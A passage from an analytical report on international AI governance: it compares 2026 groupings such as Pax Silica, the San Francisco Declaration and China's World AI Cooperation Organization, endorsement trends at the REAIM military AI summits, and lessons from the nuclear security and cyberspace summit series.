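The next text was more specific, and fewer members signed it. In November 2026 ten countries agreed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories and describes an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed to treat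 protecting supply chains as a shared task. They planned five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

All seven founders of Pax Silica signed the new declaration, but none of the ten partners from June did. Britain was the only European signatory. As at Bletchley, a core within a larger group agreed to something more specific, though it is unclear whether the United States invited the other partners to sign. The core was also concerned with keeping technology away from rivals, a separate problem from whether the technology is safe under its makers' control.

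China is the most important absentee, and the group's purpose is widely understood to be reducing dependence on it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Canada and France are the only G7 countries that have not signed the founding declaration themselves, although France takes part indirectly through the EU's signature.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

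China proposed its own international body at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it. They included Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). That makes 28, so China is probably the twenty-ninth.

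Unlike any summit declaration, the founding agreement creates an intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai. It is vaguer about what members must do. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and governance, and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". Chinese officials have presented the organisation as a response to the needs of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony.

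A government with few computers and engineers may find this offer more attractive than another discussion of catastrophic risk. The participants in Brookings' July discussion described China's pitch as help in building domestic capability, in contrast to an exclusive club. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

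The participants doubted how much the organisation would do. They thought it was for show, with few senior signatories and no clear commitments, and that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. They also said few African countries had joined. Ten African countries were founders, which is more than a third of the total but fewer than a fifth of Africa's governments.

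The United States may be absent for at least two reasons. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complained that China had put "World" in the body's name and left out the United States. But the US government rejects even the UN's modest role in AI governance, so it would probably not have joined a body based in Shanghai even if invited.

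### Two calls for tighter control

In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI, which 22 countries and the European Commission backed at launch. Finland, Norway and the EU had all joined Pax Silica between April and June, so joining an American group had not committed them to the American view of regulation. But the call does not create any controls by itself, and about four times as many countries endorsed the much milder text in New Delhi.

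Two months later six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

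Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although both had signed stronger voluntary commitments in Seoul. The Paris Call's company promises are therefore unlikely to have been too demanding for them. They may have seen little benefit in signing, or preferred not to endorse a French initiative that their own government had not joined.

Shared alerts would still be useful if the signatories sent them. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model could warn others before they release a similar one. The value of these alerts depends on who takes part, and Google DeepMind is one of the three developers whose warnings would matter most.

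### Company executives at the G7 lunch

Companies had attended every AI summit, but in June 2026 some of them also joined a G7 summit, which is normally for heads of government. France, which hosted it in Évian from 15 to 17 June, invited executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce, as well as several start-ups. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Brookings called this unprecedented.

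France had a practical case for inviting the companies. Governments can promise to have models tested, but the companies own the models and know most about them. The companies also have interests that their home governments do not represent. In the same month that an Anthropic executive was on France's guest list, the US government cut off the company's foreign customers, so an American delegation could hardly have represented Anthropic on that subject.

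The arrangement gave companies an unusual advantage, though, because they could argue about regulation directly with the people who decide on it. Brookings' account mentions no campaigners or trade unions at the lunch. The guest list also covered only a few of the countries that AI affects. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part in the wider summit as partners.

The G7 leaders did not reach an agreement on frontier AI, even though the leading developers were in the room. They adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that covers age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated abuse material. The declarations did not mention the reporting framework of the G7's own Hiroshima Process, even though it had been updated in May. The invitation to lunch also committed companies to little, since neither Google nor Meta signed France's call five months later.

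In July, Rwanda's president, the chief executive of Salesforce and the head of the UN's technology agency launched a more permanent arrangement, the AI for Good Global Commission, with about 44 members. Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is not a forum for safety rules. But national leaders and heads of UN agencies now sit on it as fellow members with executives from companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

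### Who belongs to more than one group

The membership lists overlap more than talk of rival blocs suggests, although most of the overlap is among American allies.

| Member | Institute network | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
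| European Union | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Canada, France | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Russia | No | No | No | Yes |

Only Singapore and Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation. Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration. It was already a member of the Chinese-led organisation when the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, which called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain.

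Both countries depend on trade with the United States and China, so they have good reasons to avoid choosing between them, though neither has explained its decision this way. They can belong to both groups because neither group demands much. If Pax Silica began to require limits on exports to China, or if the Shanghai body adopted technical standards that conflicted with American ones, belonging to both would become much harder.

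### Do small groups split the wider coalition?

Several participants in the Brookings discussion feared that Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization would deepen the world's division into two camps. The membership figures support this concern, since only two of the groups' 51 members after June belonged to both. Officials from the two groups also compete for the same undecided governments, with Pax Silica offering access to American chips and models and the other group offering to help governments build their own systems.

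The division came before these groups, so they did not cause it. Britain held a meeting of "like-minded" governments without China on the second day of the first summit, more than two years before Pax Silica began. China has also continued to reach some agreements with other governments since both groups were founded. On 2 September 2026, G20 innovation ministers, including China's representatives, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies. It covered innovation policy, training, intellectual property, standards and investment, which are easier to agree on than safety.

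The opposing argument, that small groups can do work a large meeting could not, is convincing for the institute network. Its members ran three joint tests and agreed on how to report results, which would have been difficult with 90 governments, most of which have no testing staff. The argument is weaker for Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, because neither has produced much yet that depended on keeping its membership narrow. It is weaker still for the two calls for control, which would gain from every important government or company that joined.

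The network also shows that a small group can form without dividing the larger one. Its members kept attending the summits and signed the declaration in New Delhi alongside China. However, the group most capable of testing frontier models does not include China, which has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power.

None of these groups brings the United States and China together to work on the risks of frontier AI, but the two countries have begun to discuss AI with each other outside these groups. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a subject of Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September.

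## Summits on military AI: full rooms and fewer signatures

The civilian AI summits leave out military uses, which governments discuss in a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. The second followed in Seoul in September 2024, and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

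Like the civilian summits, the military ones have a new host each time and end with a non-binding text. Their attendance figures are also good enough to estimate what share of the governments present endorsed the text.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| States attending | About 80 | 90 to 96 | 85 |
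| States endorsing | 57 | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 by July |
| Endorsements as a share of attendance | About 71% | 64–68% | 41% at the close, 53% by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Did not endorse |
| Israel | Attended but did not endorse | Unclear | Did not endorse |

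### How firm the figures are

The attendance figure for The Hague is the least reliable. *REAIM 2023* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) lists 2,000 attendees from 100 countries, with "80 government representatives". If that means 80 delegations, about 71 per cent of them endorsed the text. If it means 80 people, fewer governments may have come and the share would be higher. The Reuters article *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023) reported more than 60 signatories, but the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of 57 names, including Palestine, which is not a UN member state.

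*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 61 endorsing states for the Seoul summit and "over 90" at the ministers' round table. Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reports that 96 nations sent government representatives. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article published on Daum, also gives 96, but as the number of countries that participants of all kinds came from. The share endorsing was 64 per cent if 96 governments attended and 68 per cent if 90 did.

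At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration on the closing day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Reuters, 2026). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, puts the total at 40 by 26 February. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 signatories in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Some of the late signatories may not have attended, so the closing-day figure of 41 per cent better measures agreement among those who did.

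Attendance fell by at most 12 per cent between Seoul and A Coruña. Endorsements counted on the closing day fell by 43 per cent, or by 26 per cent when late signatures are included.

### Who dropped out

Of the 57 governments on the Dutch list, 33 are also on the Spanish list three years later, a retention rate of 58 per cent. The other 24 dropped off and 12 new ones joined, so the total fell by only 12. The new names include Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines, Senegal and Ukraine.

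The United States and China are the most important of the 24 that left. All six endorsers from the Arab Middle East also left: Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar and Yemen. So did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Reluctance to accept limits that neighbouring Russia would ignore is a poor explanation for their absence, because Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and endorsed the text.

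### From general concern to practical steps

The REAIM Call to Action (2023) has 25 short paragraphs, most of which recognise, acknowledge or encourage something. The signatories admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to. They promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions, and invited states to write national strategies. They warned that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage, while adopting it too early could cause accidental harm. The text does not mention nuclear or autonomous weapons.

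Critics thought the Call to Action required almost nothing. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that states could develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". Her reading is fair, and the text has little depth as Downs and colleagues define it.

The Blueprint for Action was more specific, with 20 clauses covering risk assessments, human control and measures to build confidence between militaries. Its endorsers agreed on the need to keep AI from helping terrorists and others acquire weapons of mass destruction. They also called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

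Seventeen months later, the Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) said it was time for "operationalization" of the earlier principles. The 35 initial signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, rigorous testing and training for personnel. They also encouraged states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

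The signatories left out the Blueprint's point about nuclear weapons. RSIS found this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals. The signatories also left out two ideas from an expert commission attached to the summits: a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

### Did the wording or the politics change?

Endorsements rose from 57 in The Hague to 61 in Seoul, although the share of attending states that endorsed fell slightly. The Seoul text was more specific, so more specific wording was not enough by itself to drive governments away. A Dutch minister described the difference to Reuters as a move from "shared understanding" towards action, and most attending governments accepted it.

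China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussion, but it was among roughly 30 states that attended without endorsing the Blueprint, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that China objected mainly to the language on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

On that account, China did not endorse the Blueprint in 2024 because of its nuclear clause. The Pathways to Action left the clause out in 2026, but China did not endorse that text either. Neither did the United States, which had accepted the clause in 2024. The nuclear wording therefore cannot explain either government's position in 2026, though it may explain China's in 2024.

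By then the United States had a new administration, which had already refused to sign the civilian statement in Paris. Several attendees and delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also cited concern that the United States might annex Greenland, and thought that governments had lost momentum because the summit, planned for the second half of 2025, took place months late.

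There is also direct evidence that the wording mattered. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing "more concrete policies". Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon".

The wording and the politics both changed between Seoul and A Coruña, so the figures alone don't show how much each mattered. Politics better explains the American refusal, since Washington had accepted similar principles before. Concrete wording probably explains more of the hesitation among smaller states, though few of them have said so publicly.

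### The fear of being bound while rivals are not

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the choice at A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma", the game-theory term for a situation where both sides gain from restraint but each is tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues used tariffs to describe the same problem. Brekelmans said governments wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries, and he named Russia and China as countries "moving very fast".

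The problem is more acute here than in trade, because a country that holds back could lose a war. Reuters reported in 2023 that the United States and other powerful countries were reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI because they feared their rivals would gain an advantage.

However, it has two weaknesses as an explanation for A Coruña. Brekelmans' own government endorsed the Pathways to Action, so he was describing a general difficulty. The document also created no legal limits, though governments that stayed out may have worried that allies or voters would hold them to it anyway, or that it would become the basis for a treaty.

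Ukraine is a difficult case for this explanation. It was using AI-enabled drones against Russia, which had endorsed none of the texts, so Ukraine had more reason than almost any other country to fear one-sided limits. It still endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways to Action. Either Ukraine did not expect the texts to restrict it, or it valued the other signatories' support more than it feared the limits.

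The United States and China later reached their own understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced it in November (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Nine months earlier, both governments had declined to endorse a text based on much the same idea, though they probably had no objection to the idea itself.

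An agreement between two rivals also addresses part of the fear Brekelmans described, because each accepts the principle only if the other does. But the principle, as Bessent described it, is so broad that two governments could both claim to follow it while giving people very different amounts of control.

### Russia and Israel

The hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, in The Hague, because of its invasion of Ukraine, and The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) confirms that it was not invited to the second, in Seoul, either. Its missing endorsements therefore don't show what it would have signed.

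Israel attended the summit in The Hague but did not sign, and it is not on Spain's list. Its position on the Blueprint is harder to establish because South Korea announced a total but named only some of the endorsers. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Israel said it had voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI and had recently endorsed a separate American declaration. It asked for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach" that would not stigmatise the technology.

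### The American declaration as a check

In The Hague, the United States presented its own principles, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Like the summit texts, it is a political commitment and not a treaty, but it is more direct about what governments should do. Endorsing states agree that they should ensure their military organisations "adopt and implement" the principles, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point.

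Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined by November 2023. The Blaze, an American news site, reported that 53 had joined by the time of the endorsers' first conference, with Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those missing. Israel joined later, which would bring the total to at least 54 if none had left.

That is close to the 57 on the Dutch list, even though the American text was more direct, so specific wording alone did not deter governments. China signed the weaker text from The Hague but not the American one. It may have disliked the wording, the sponsor or both. In The Hague its representative, Jian Tan, had urged countries to oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to work through the United Nations.

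Many governments attended the REAIM summits without signing. The American declaration had the opposite gap, since only 42 of its 53 endorsers were expected at the first conference.

### Attendance, signatures and votes

Attendance at the REAIM summits has been fairly stable, with about 80 governments at the first, at least 90 at the second and 85 at the third. But most of the governments at the third summit, in A Coruña, did not endorse its text on the closing day. Governments also attend to watch their rivals, influence the wording or avoid being left out, none of which requires agreeing with the result.

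Endorsing a summit document can also be a poor guide to how a government will vote on the same subject at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly voted on resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. A year earlier in Seoul, Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States had all endorsed the Blueprint, which included a clause on human control of nuclear decisions. The resolution was a different text, and a government could support one and oppose the other.

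Some observers thought that the UN's work on military AI had drawn governments away from the summits. RSIS rejected this because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the main UN resolutions on the subject. Their sponsorship shows what the founders intended, but other governments could still have preferred the UN. China had asked in 2023 for the UN to be the preferred forum.

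The military summits are only partly comparable to the civilian ones. Defence ministries plan for particular enemies, so they see the risks of one-sided restraint more readily than ministries that regulate AI companies. The two series can also move in opposite directions, as they did in February 2026, when a record number of countries, including the United States and China, signed the text of the civilian summit in New Delhi. Both governments had declined to sign the military text two weeks earlier, so a refusal in one series is weak evidence of what a government will do in the other.

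Losing both powers has not ended the series of military summits. In February RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth, but *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that Kenya has since agreed to host one in Nairobi in April 2027. Kenya is not on the list from The Hague, but it co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the Pathways to Action. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the meeting would focus on putting responsible AI into practice. RSIS had suggested that a fourth summit might need to abandon final texts, which would leave no new endorsements to count.

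## Earlier summit series on nuclear security and cyberspace

The AI summits are only three years old, so nobody knows how they will end, but two earlier series have already ended. Governments held four Nuclear Security Summits from 2010 to 2016 and five Global Conferences on Cyberspace from 2011 to 2017. Like the AI summits, both moved from host to host and relied on voluntary promises. The nuclear summits ended when their organisers had planned, while the cyberspace conferences stopped after the fifth, although participants had expected a sixth.

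### Four nuclear summits with almost the same members

President Barack Obama proposed the first nuclear security summit in April 2009, as part of an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He wanted to stop terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. The summits covered only civilian stocks, such as fuel for research reactors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The numbers of countries and joint statements below come from the same source.

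| Summit | Countries | Heads of state or government | Joint statements by some of the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | 37 or 38 | None |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | About 39 | 13 |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | 33 | 14 |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | 35 | 21 |

The leader counts come mostly from delegation lists and exclude vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and crown princes. For 2010, the White House's *World Leaders and Heads of Delegation Attending the Nuclear Security Summit* names 37, while the Arms Control Association counts 38. The 2016 figure is a count from the list in *2016 Nuclear Security Summit* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

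Some accounts give much higher numbers. Rauf's *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security* reports 53 heads of state and government at The Hague, and the Nuclear Security Summit's own page, *2014*, mentions "58 world leaders". Both figures include ministers who led delegations, and the higher one also includes officials from international organisations. Twenty of the 53 countries sent no head of state or government.

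Membership of the nuclear security summits hardly changed. South Korea invited six more countries in 2012 (Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania), and all 47 original participants returned. All 53 came to The Hague, and all except Russia came to the last summit. Participants adopted a communiqué by consensus at each meeting, so 98 per cent of those that endorsed the third text also endorsed the fourth, compared with 89 per cent between the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

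### Stronger pledges for those willing to make them

The communiqués encouraged governments to ratify treaties and reduce their stocks of dangerous material, but with many qualifications. Governments made firmer promises in two other ways.

At the nuclear security summits, a government could announce something it would do itself, which diplomats called a "house gift". Thirty countries made 67 such pledges in 2010. Governments reported on their progress at the next summit. By 2012 they had kept about 80 per cent of the pledges according to the Arms Control Association, or more than 90 per cent according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another American group.

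Either figure is impressive, but Downs and colleagues' warning about easy commitments applies here too, because each government chose its own pledge. Finland promised in 2014 to host a meeting, which was easy to do. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and had done so by the Seoul summit two years later. A completion rate counts both pledges equally, although Ukraine's was much deeper.

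The second method was the "gift basket", which governments first used in Seoul. One country, or a few, drafted a joint statement on a single problem, such as smuggling or the security of information. Other participants could choose whether to join, so none had a reason to weaken the statement for everyone else. A European official told the Arms Control Association that the communiqué from The Hague did not represent the "most forward thinking" because consensus had required compromise.

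The groups varied in size. In Seoul, three countries planned to convert a Mexican reactor to safer fuel, while 31 agreed to protect sensitive nuclear information. Forty-eight of the 53 participants joined at least one statement.

The most demanding statement came from the 2014 summit in The Hague. In it, 35 countries led by the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States promised to meet the intent of previously voluntary security recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The 18 summit participants that did not join included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, nuclear-armed states whose security practices were among those that mattered most.

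Some reluctant governments joined other statements later. India avoided gift baskets until the last summit, when it joined several, including ones on smuggling and on sharing best practices, according to Oneindia's *India to finally join nuclear security 'gift baskets'*.

Sources disagree on the number of baskets. The Arms Control Association counts 14 for The Hague, but Contreras writes in *Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments* that the United States alone signed 16. For 2016, the association counts 21 and Brookings counts 13. Many baskets built on earlier ones, and the sources may differ on which of these were new. The number of governments that signed each basket is a better guide to support than the number of baskets.

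Gift baskets are also a better guide to what governments want than the smaller meeting on Bletchley's second day, because Britain chose who attended that meeting. Any participant in a nuclear summit could join most of the baskets, so we can infer more from a government's decision to stay out. Countries did not have to qualify first, whereas they would have to under the core-group proposal for the AI summits.

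### Why Russia stayed away in 2016

President Dmitry Medvedev represented Russia at the first two summits, and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov at the third. *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014) reports that Russia was the only one of the 53 countries to miss an October 2014 planning session for the fourth.

The Russian foreign ministry gave its reasons on 5 November. It said that governments had already carried out most of their political commitments, so the summits had "nearly exhausted their agenda". It also complained that the planning process favoured previous hosts, and that working groups with "limited membership" would write guidelines for the UN, the IAEA and other bodies.

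In January 2016 Russia's foreign ministry confirmed that Russia would not attend the Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Interfax's *Russia to take no part in Nuclear Security Summit in Washington* (2016) reported that the ministry's spokesperson, Maria Zakharova, said no "breakthrough decisions" were pending that needed presidents and prime ministers. According to RFE/RL's *Russia Won't Attend Nuclear Security Summit In Washington*, she wanted the IAEA to lead instead and accused the summits of imposing the "opinions of a limited group of states" on international organisations.

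Russia did not mention Ukraine in these explanations, although its military intervention there had badly damaged relations with the United States. A diplomat familiar with Moscow's position told The Moscow Times that the "changed political atmosphere" had contributed to the decision, but that Russia had already had reservations at the Hague summit. Kenneth Luongo, a former American official, dated the decline to 2013, when Russia insisted on replacing an older nuclear cooperation programme with a smaller one. Andrei Baklitsky, a Russian analyst quoted by MEMRI, pointed out that the United States had never invited Iran, even though Iran had nuclear material that needed protecting.

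Russia's complaint about the process was at least partly genuine. Officials from several countries confirmed to Reif and Horner that other governments had also objected. But those governments attended the planning meeting, where they could try to change the process. The claim that the agenda was exhausted is weaker, since governments made many new pledges in 2016, including one by Argentina to eliminate its highly enriched uranium.

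Russia still supported some nuclear security work despite its absence. In September 2014, a month before it missed the planning session, it helped the United States remove highly enriched uranium from Poland and Kazakhstan. But it had also told Washington that it would sign no new contracts for joint work on the security of nuclear sites inside Russia.

Russia had already sent a minister instead of its president to The Hague and stayed out of the group of 35. These were early signs of its withdrawal, but neither would have been enough to predict it. India also sent its foreign minister and stayed out of the group, but its prime minister attended the next summit.

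The last nuclear security summit retained 98 per cent of the previous participants but lost Russia, which held the world's largest stockpile of nuclear material. The main weakness of retention as a measure is that it counts every country equally, so Russia's absence lowers it no more than Gabon's would.

### What outlasted the nuclear summits

The clearest legal result was an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It extended the convention's protections and required countries to punish nuclear smuggling. Governments had agreed to the amendment in 2005, but it needed more ratifications to take effect. In Seoul, 15 countries promised to ratify it, and all participants aimed to bring it into force by 2014.

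They missed that target by two years. The amendment received the last ratifications it needed in 2016, more than a decade after it opened for signature, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted. The summits were voluntary, but the pledges made there helped bring about a binding treaty change by giving countries a public deadline and an occasion on which others would ask about it. Some countries would probably have ratified the amendment without the summits.

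Participants also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action to Strengthen Global Nuclear Security Architecture* lists 39 summit participants that intended to join, along with the UN and Interpol, while the Arms Control Association counts 40. Countries that had never attended a summit could join too. According to the official text in the Public Papers of the Presidents, the group's tasks include meeting annually alongside the IAEA's general conference and assessing whether governments carry out their summit pledges.

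About a quarter of the countries at the last summit did not sign up at first, so the group was smaller than the summits it replaced. But its members could meet without a new host, presidents or a separate trip, because they already had a reason to attend the IAEA conference.

The leaders also adopted five action plans, each for an existing organisation or initiative, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol. These were also voluntary. The final communiqué, reproduced in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016), said the summit marked the end of the process "in this format".

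Since at least 2014, organisers had intended the 2016 meeting to be the last, so Russia's absence did not end the series. The *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, found significant achievements but considerable gaps. A paper for the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, predicted that the voluntary commitments, progress reports and contact group would endure. It also called the circumstances behind the summits unusual, "if not unique", so the same methods may not work everywhere.

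### Five cyberspace conferences that kept growing

The cyberspace series began in 2011, when Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, proposed a meeting on "rules of the road" for cyberspace. *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, a history from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, describes the proposal as a response to Russia and China, which were promoting an approach to controlling the internet based on national sovereignty. Hague wanted more countries to support an open internet and shared norms of behaviour.

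Britain held the first conference in London that year, with sessions on economic growth, social benefits, reliable access, international security and cybercrime. The later meetings grew quickly.

| Conference | Participants | Ministers | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest, 2012 | About 700 from 60 countries | Nearly 20, including heads of state | No agreed direction for the series |
| Seoul, 2013 | 1,600 | 43 | Seoul Framework, agreed by participants |
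| The Hague, 2015 | Nearly 1,800 from about 100 countries | 21, or more than 60 | Chair's statement |
| New Delhi, 2017 | Close to 4,000 from 124 countries | 26 or 33 | Chair's statement |

The Budapest figures come from CircleID's *The London Process Arrived in Budapest* (2012), which already asked whether the series was "another travel circus". For The Hague, IDSA counts 21 countries represented by ministers, but Internet Society's *Global Conference on Cyber Space (GCCS 2017)* gives more than 60. The sources do not explain the gap. One of them may count deputy ministers, or may be wrong. The figures therefore do not reliably show whether ministers' interest rose or fell after Seoul.

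The hosts of the 2017 Global Conference on Cyberspace in New Delhi reported close to 4,000 delegates and 33 ministerial delegations, according to Kamel's *ICANN Participation in Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017). Global Partners Digital, a British digital rights organisation, counted 26 ministers in *GCCS2017* (2017).

Total participation rose almost sixfold in five years, while the final texts became weaker. In Seoul, participants discussed and agreed to a statement that the hosts had drafted. In The Hague, the chair summarised the discussion in a statement that nobody had to sign. India hoped for a "Delhi Declaration", but governments could not agree on one, so it also issued a chair's statement.

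Access for civil society varied with the host. The Dutch invited every civil society group that registered and let participants comment on the draft chair's statement. India also opened registration to everyone, but did not explain how it chose whom to invite. *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017), the transcript of an Internet Governance Forum review meeting, records that several local groups registered but never received an invitation. Academia and civil society together made up 5 per cent of participants, according to official figures. India's open exhibition at the 2026 AI summit was therefore a change from how it had run its cyberspace conference.

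### China and Russia at the cyberspace conferences

China took part in the conferences but disputed their purpose. In Budapest, European governments emphasised internet freedom as a human right, and the Chinese representative asked whether he was at a human rights conference or a cybersecurity conference. He called for "network sovereignty" and equal rights for countries in managing the internet.

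A list of participating countries would have included both China and Russia, but neither made much effort in The Hague. IDSA reports that both were represented almost entirely by diplomats already posted to the Netherlands or nearby countries, although China also sent academics and technical experts.

This differs from Russia's withdrawal from the nuclear summits, because Russia had helped carry out the nuclear agenda before it left. The cyberspace series began partly as a response to Russian and Chinese proposals and never had either country's support.

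### Why no sixth conference followed

Participants expected another conference in 2019, but in November 2017 nobody knew who would host it. No sixth conference took place. The sources suggest several reasons, though none is an official explanation.

Finding hosts was already difficult. Mexico had agreed to hold the fifth conference but later said it could not, and India took over with less than a year to prepare. The Dutch had spent two years preparing theirs, budgeted €15 million, and helped arrange 13 preparatory events around the world. Few governments would want to spend so much on a meeting whose results they could not predict.

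The cyberspace conferences also had no permanent organisation to look for the next host, a weakness the AI summits share. At the review meeting in December 2017, Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft said that a new government took over every two years with little continuity, according to Digital Watch's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017). Her main lesson was that governments should find the next host as soon as possible.

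The purpose of the conferences had also become less clear. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Finding New Rules for the Stability of Cyberspace* argued that every conference except The Hague had fallen far short of expectations. It said the organisers had abandoned William Hague's plan to bring like-minded countries together and had adopted a "big tent" that covered almost anything related to the internet. IDSA objected that Western countries dominated the early meetings. A host who addressed one of these objections would have made the other worse.

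Finally, governments disagreed about the substance. Henriksen's *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* describes how a UN group of government experts failed in June 2017 to agree on a report about rules for cyberspace. Many of the same disputes were still unresolved five months later, when India was trying to write a declaration.

The organisational reasons are the most convincing, because governments had disagreed since Budapest but kept meeting. A deadlock makes governments less willing to host the next conference, but the series might have continued with a small secretariat and a host already chosen.

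One part of the series survived, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Twenty-nine countries, seven companies and six intergovernmental organisations founded it at The Hague. In December 2025 it presented a plan for its work up to 2027, according to the news list beside GFCE's *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017*.

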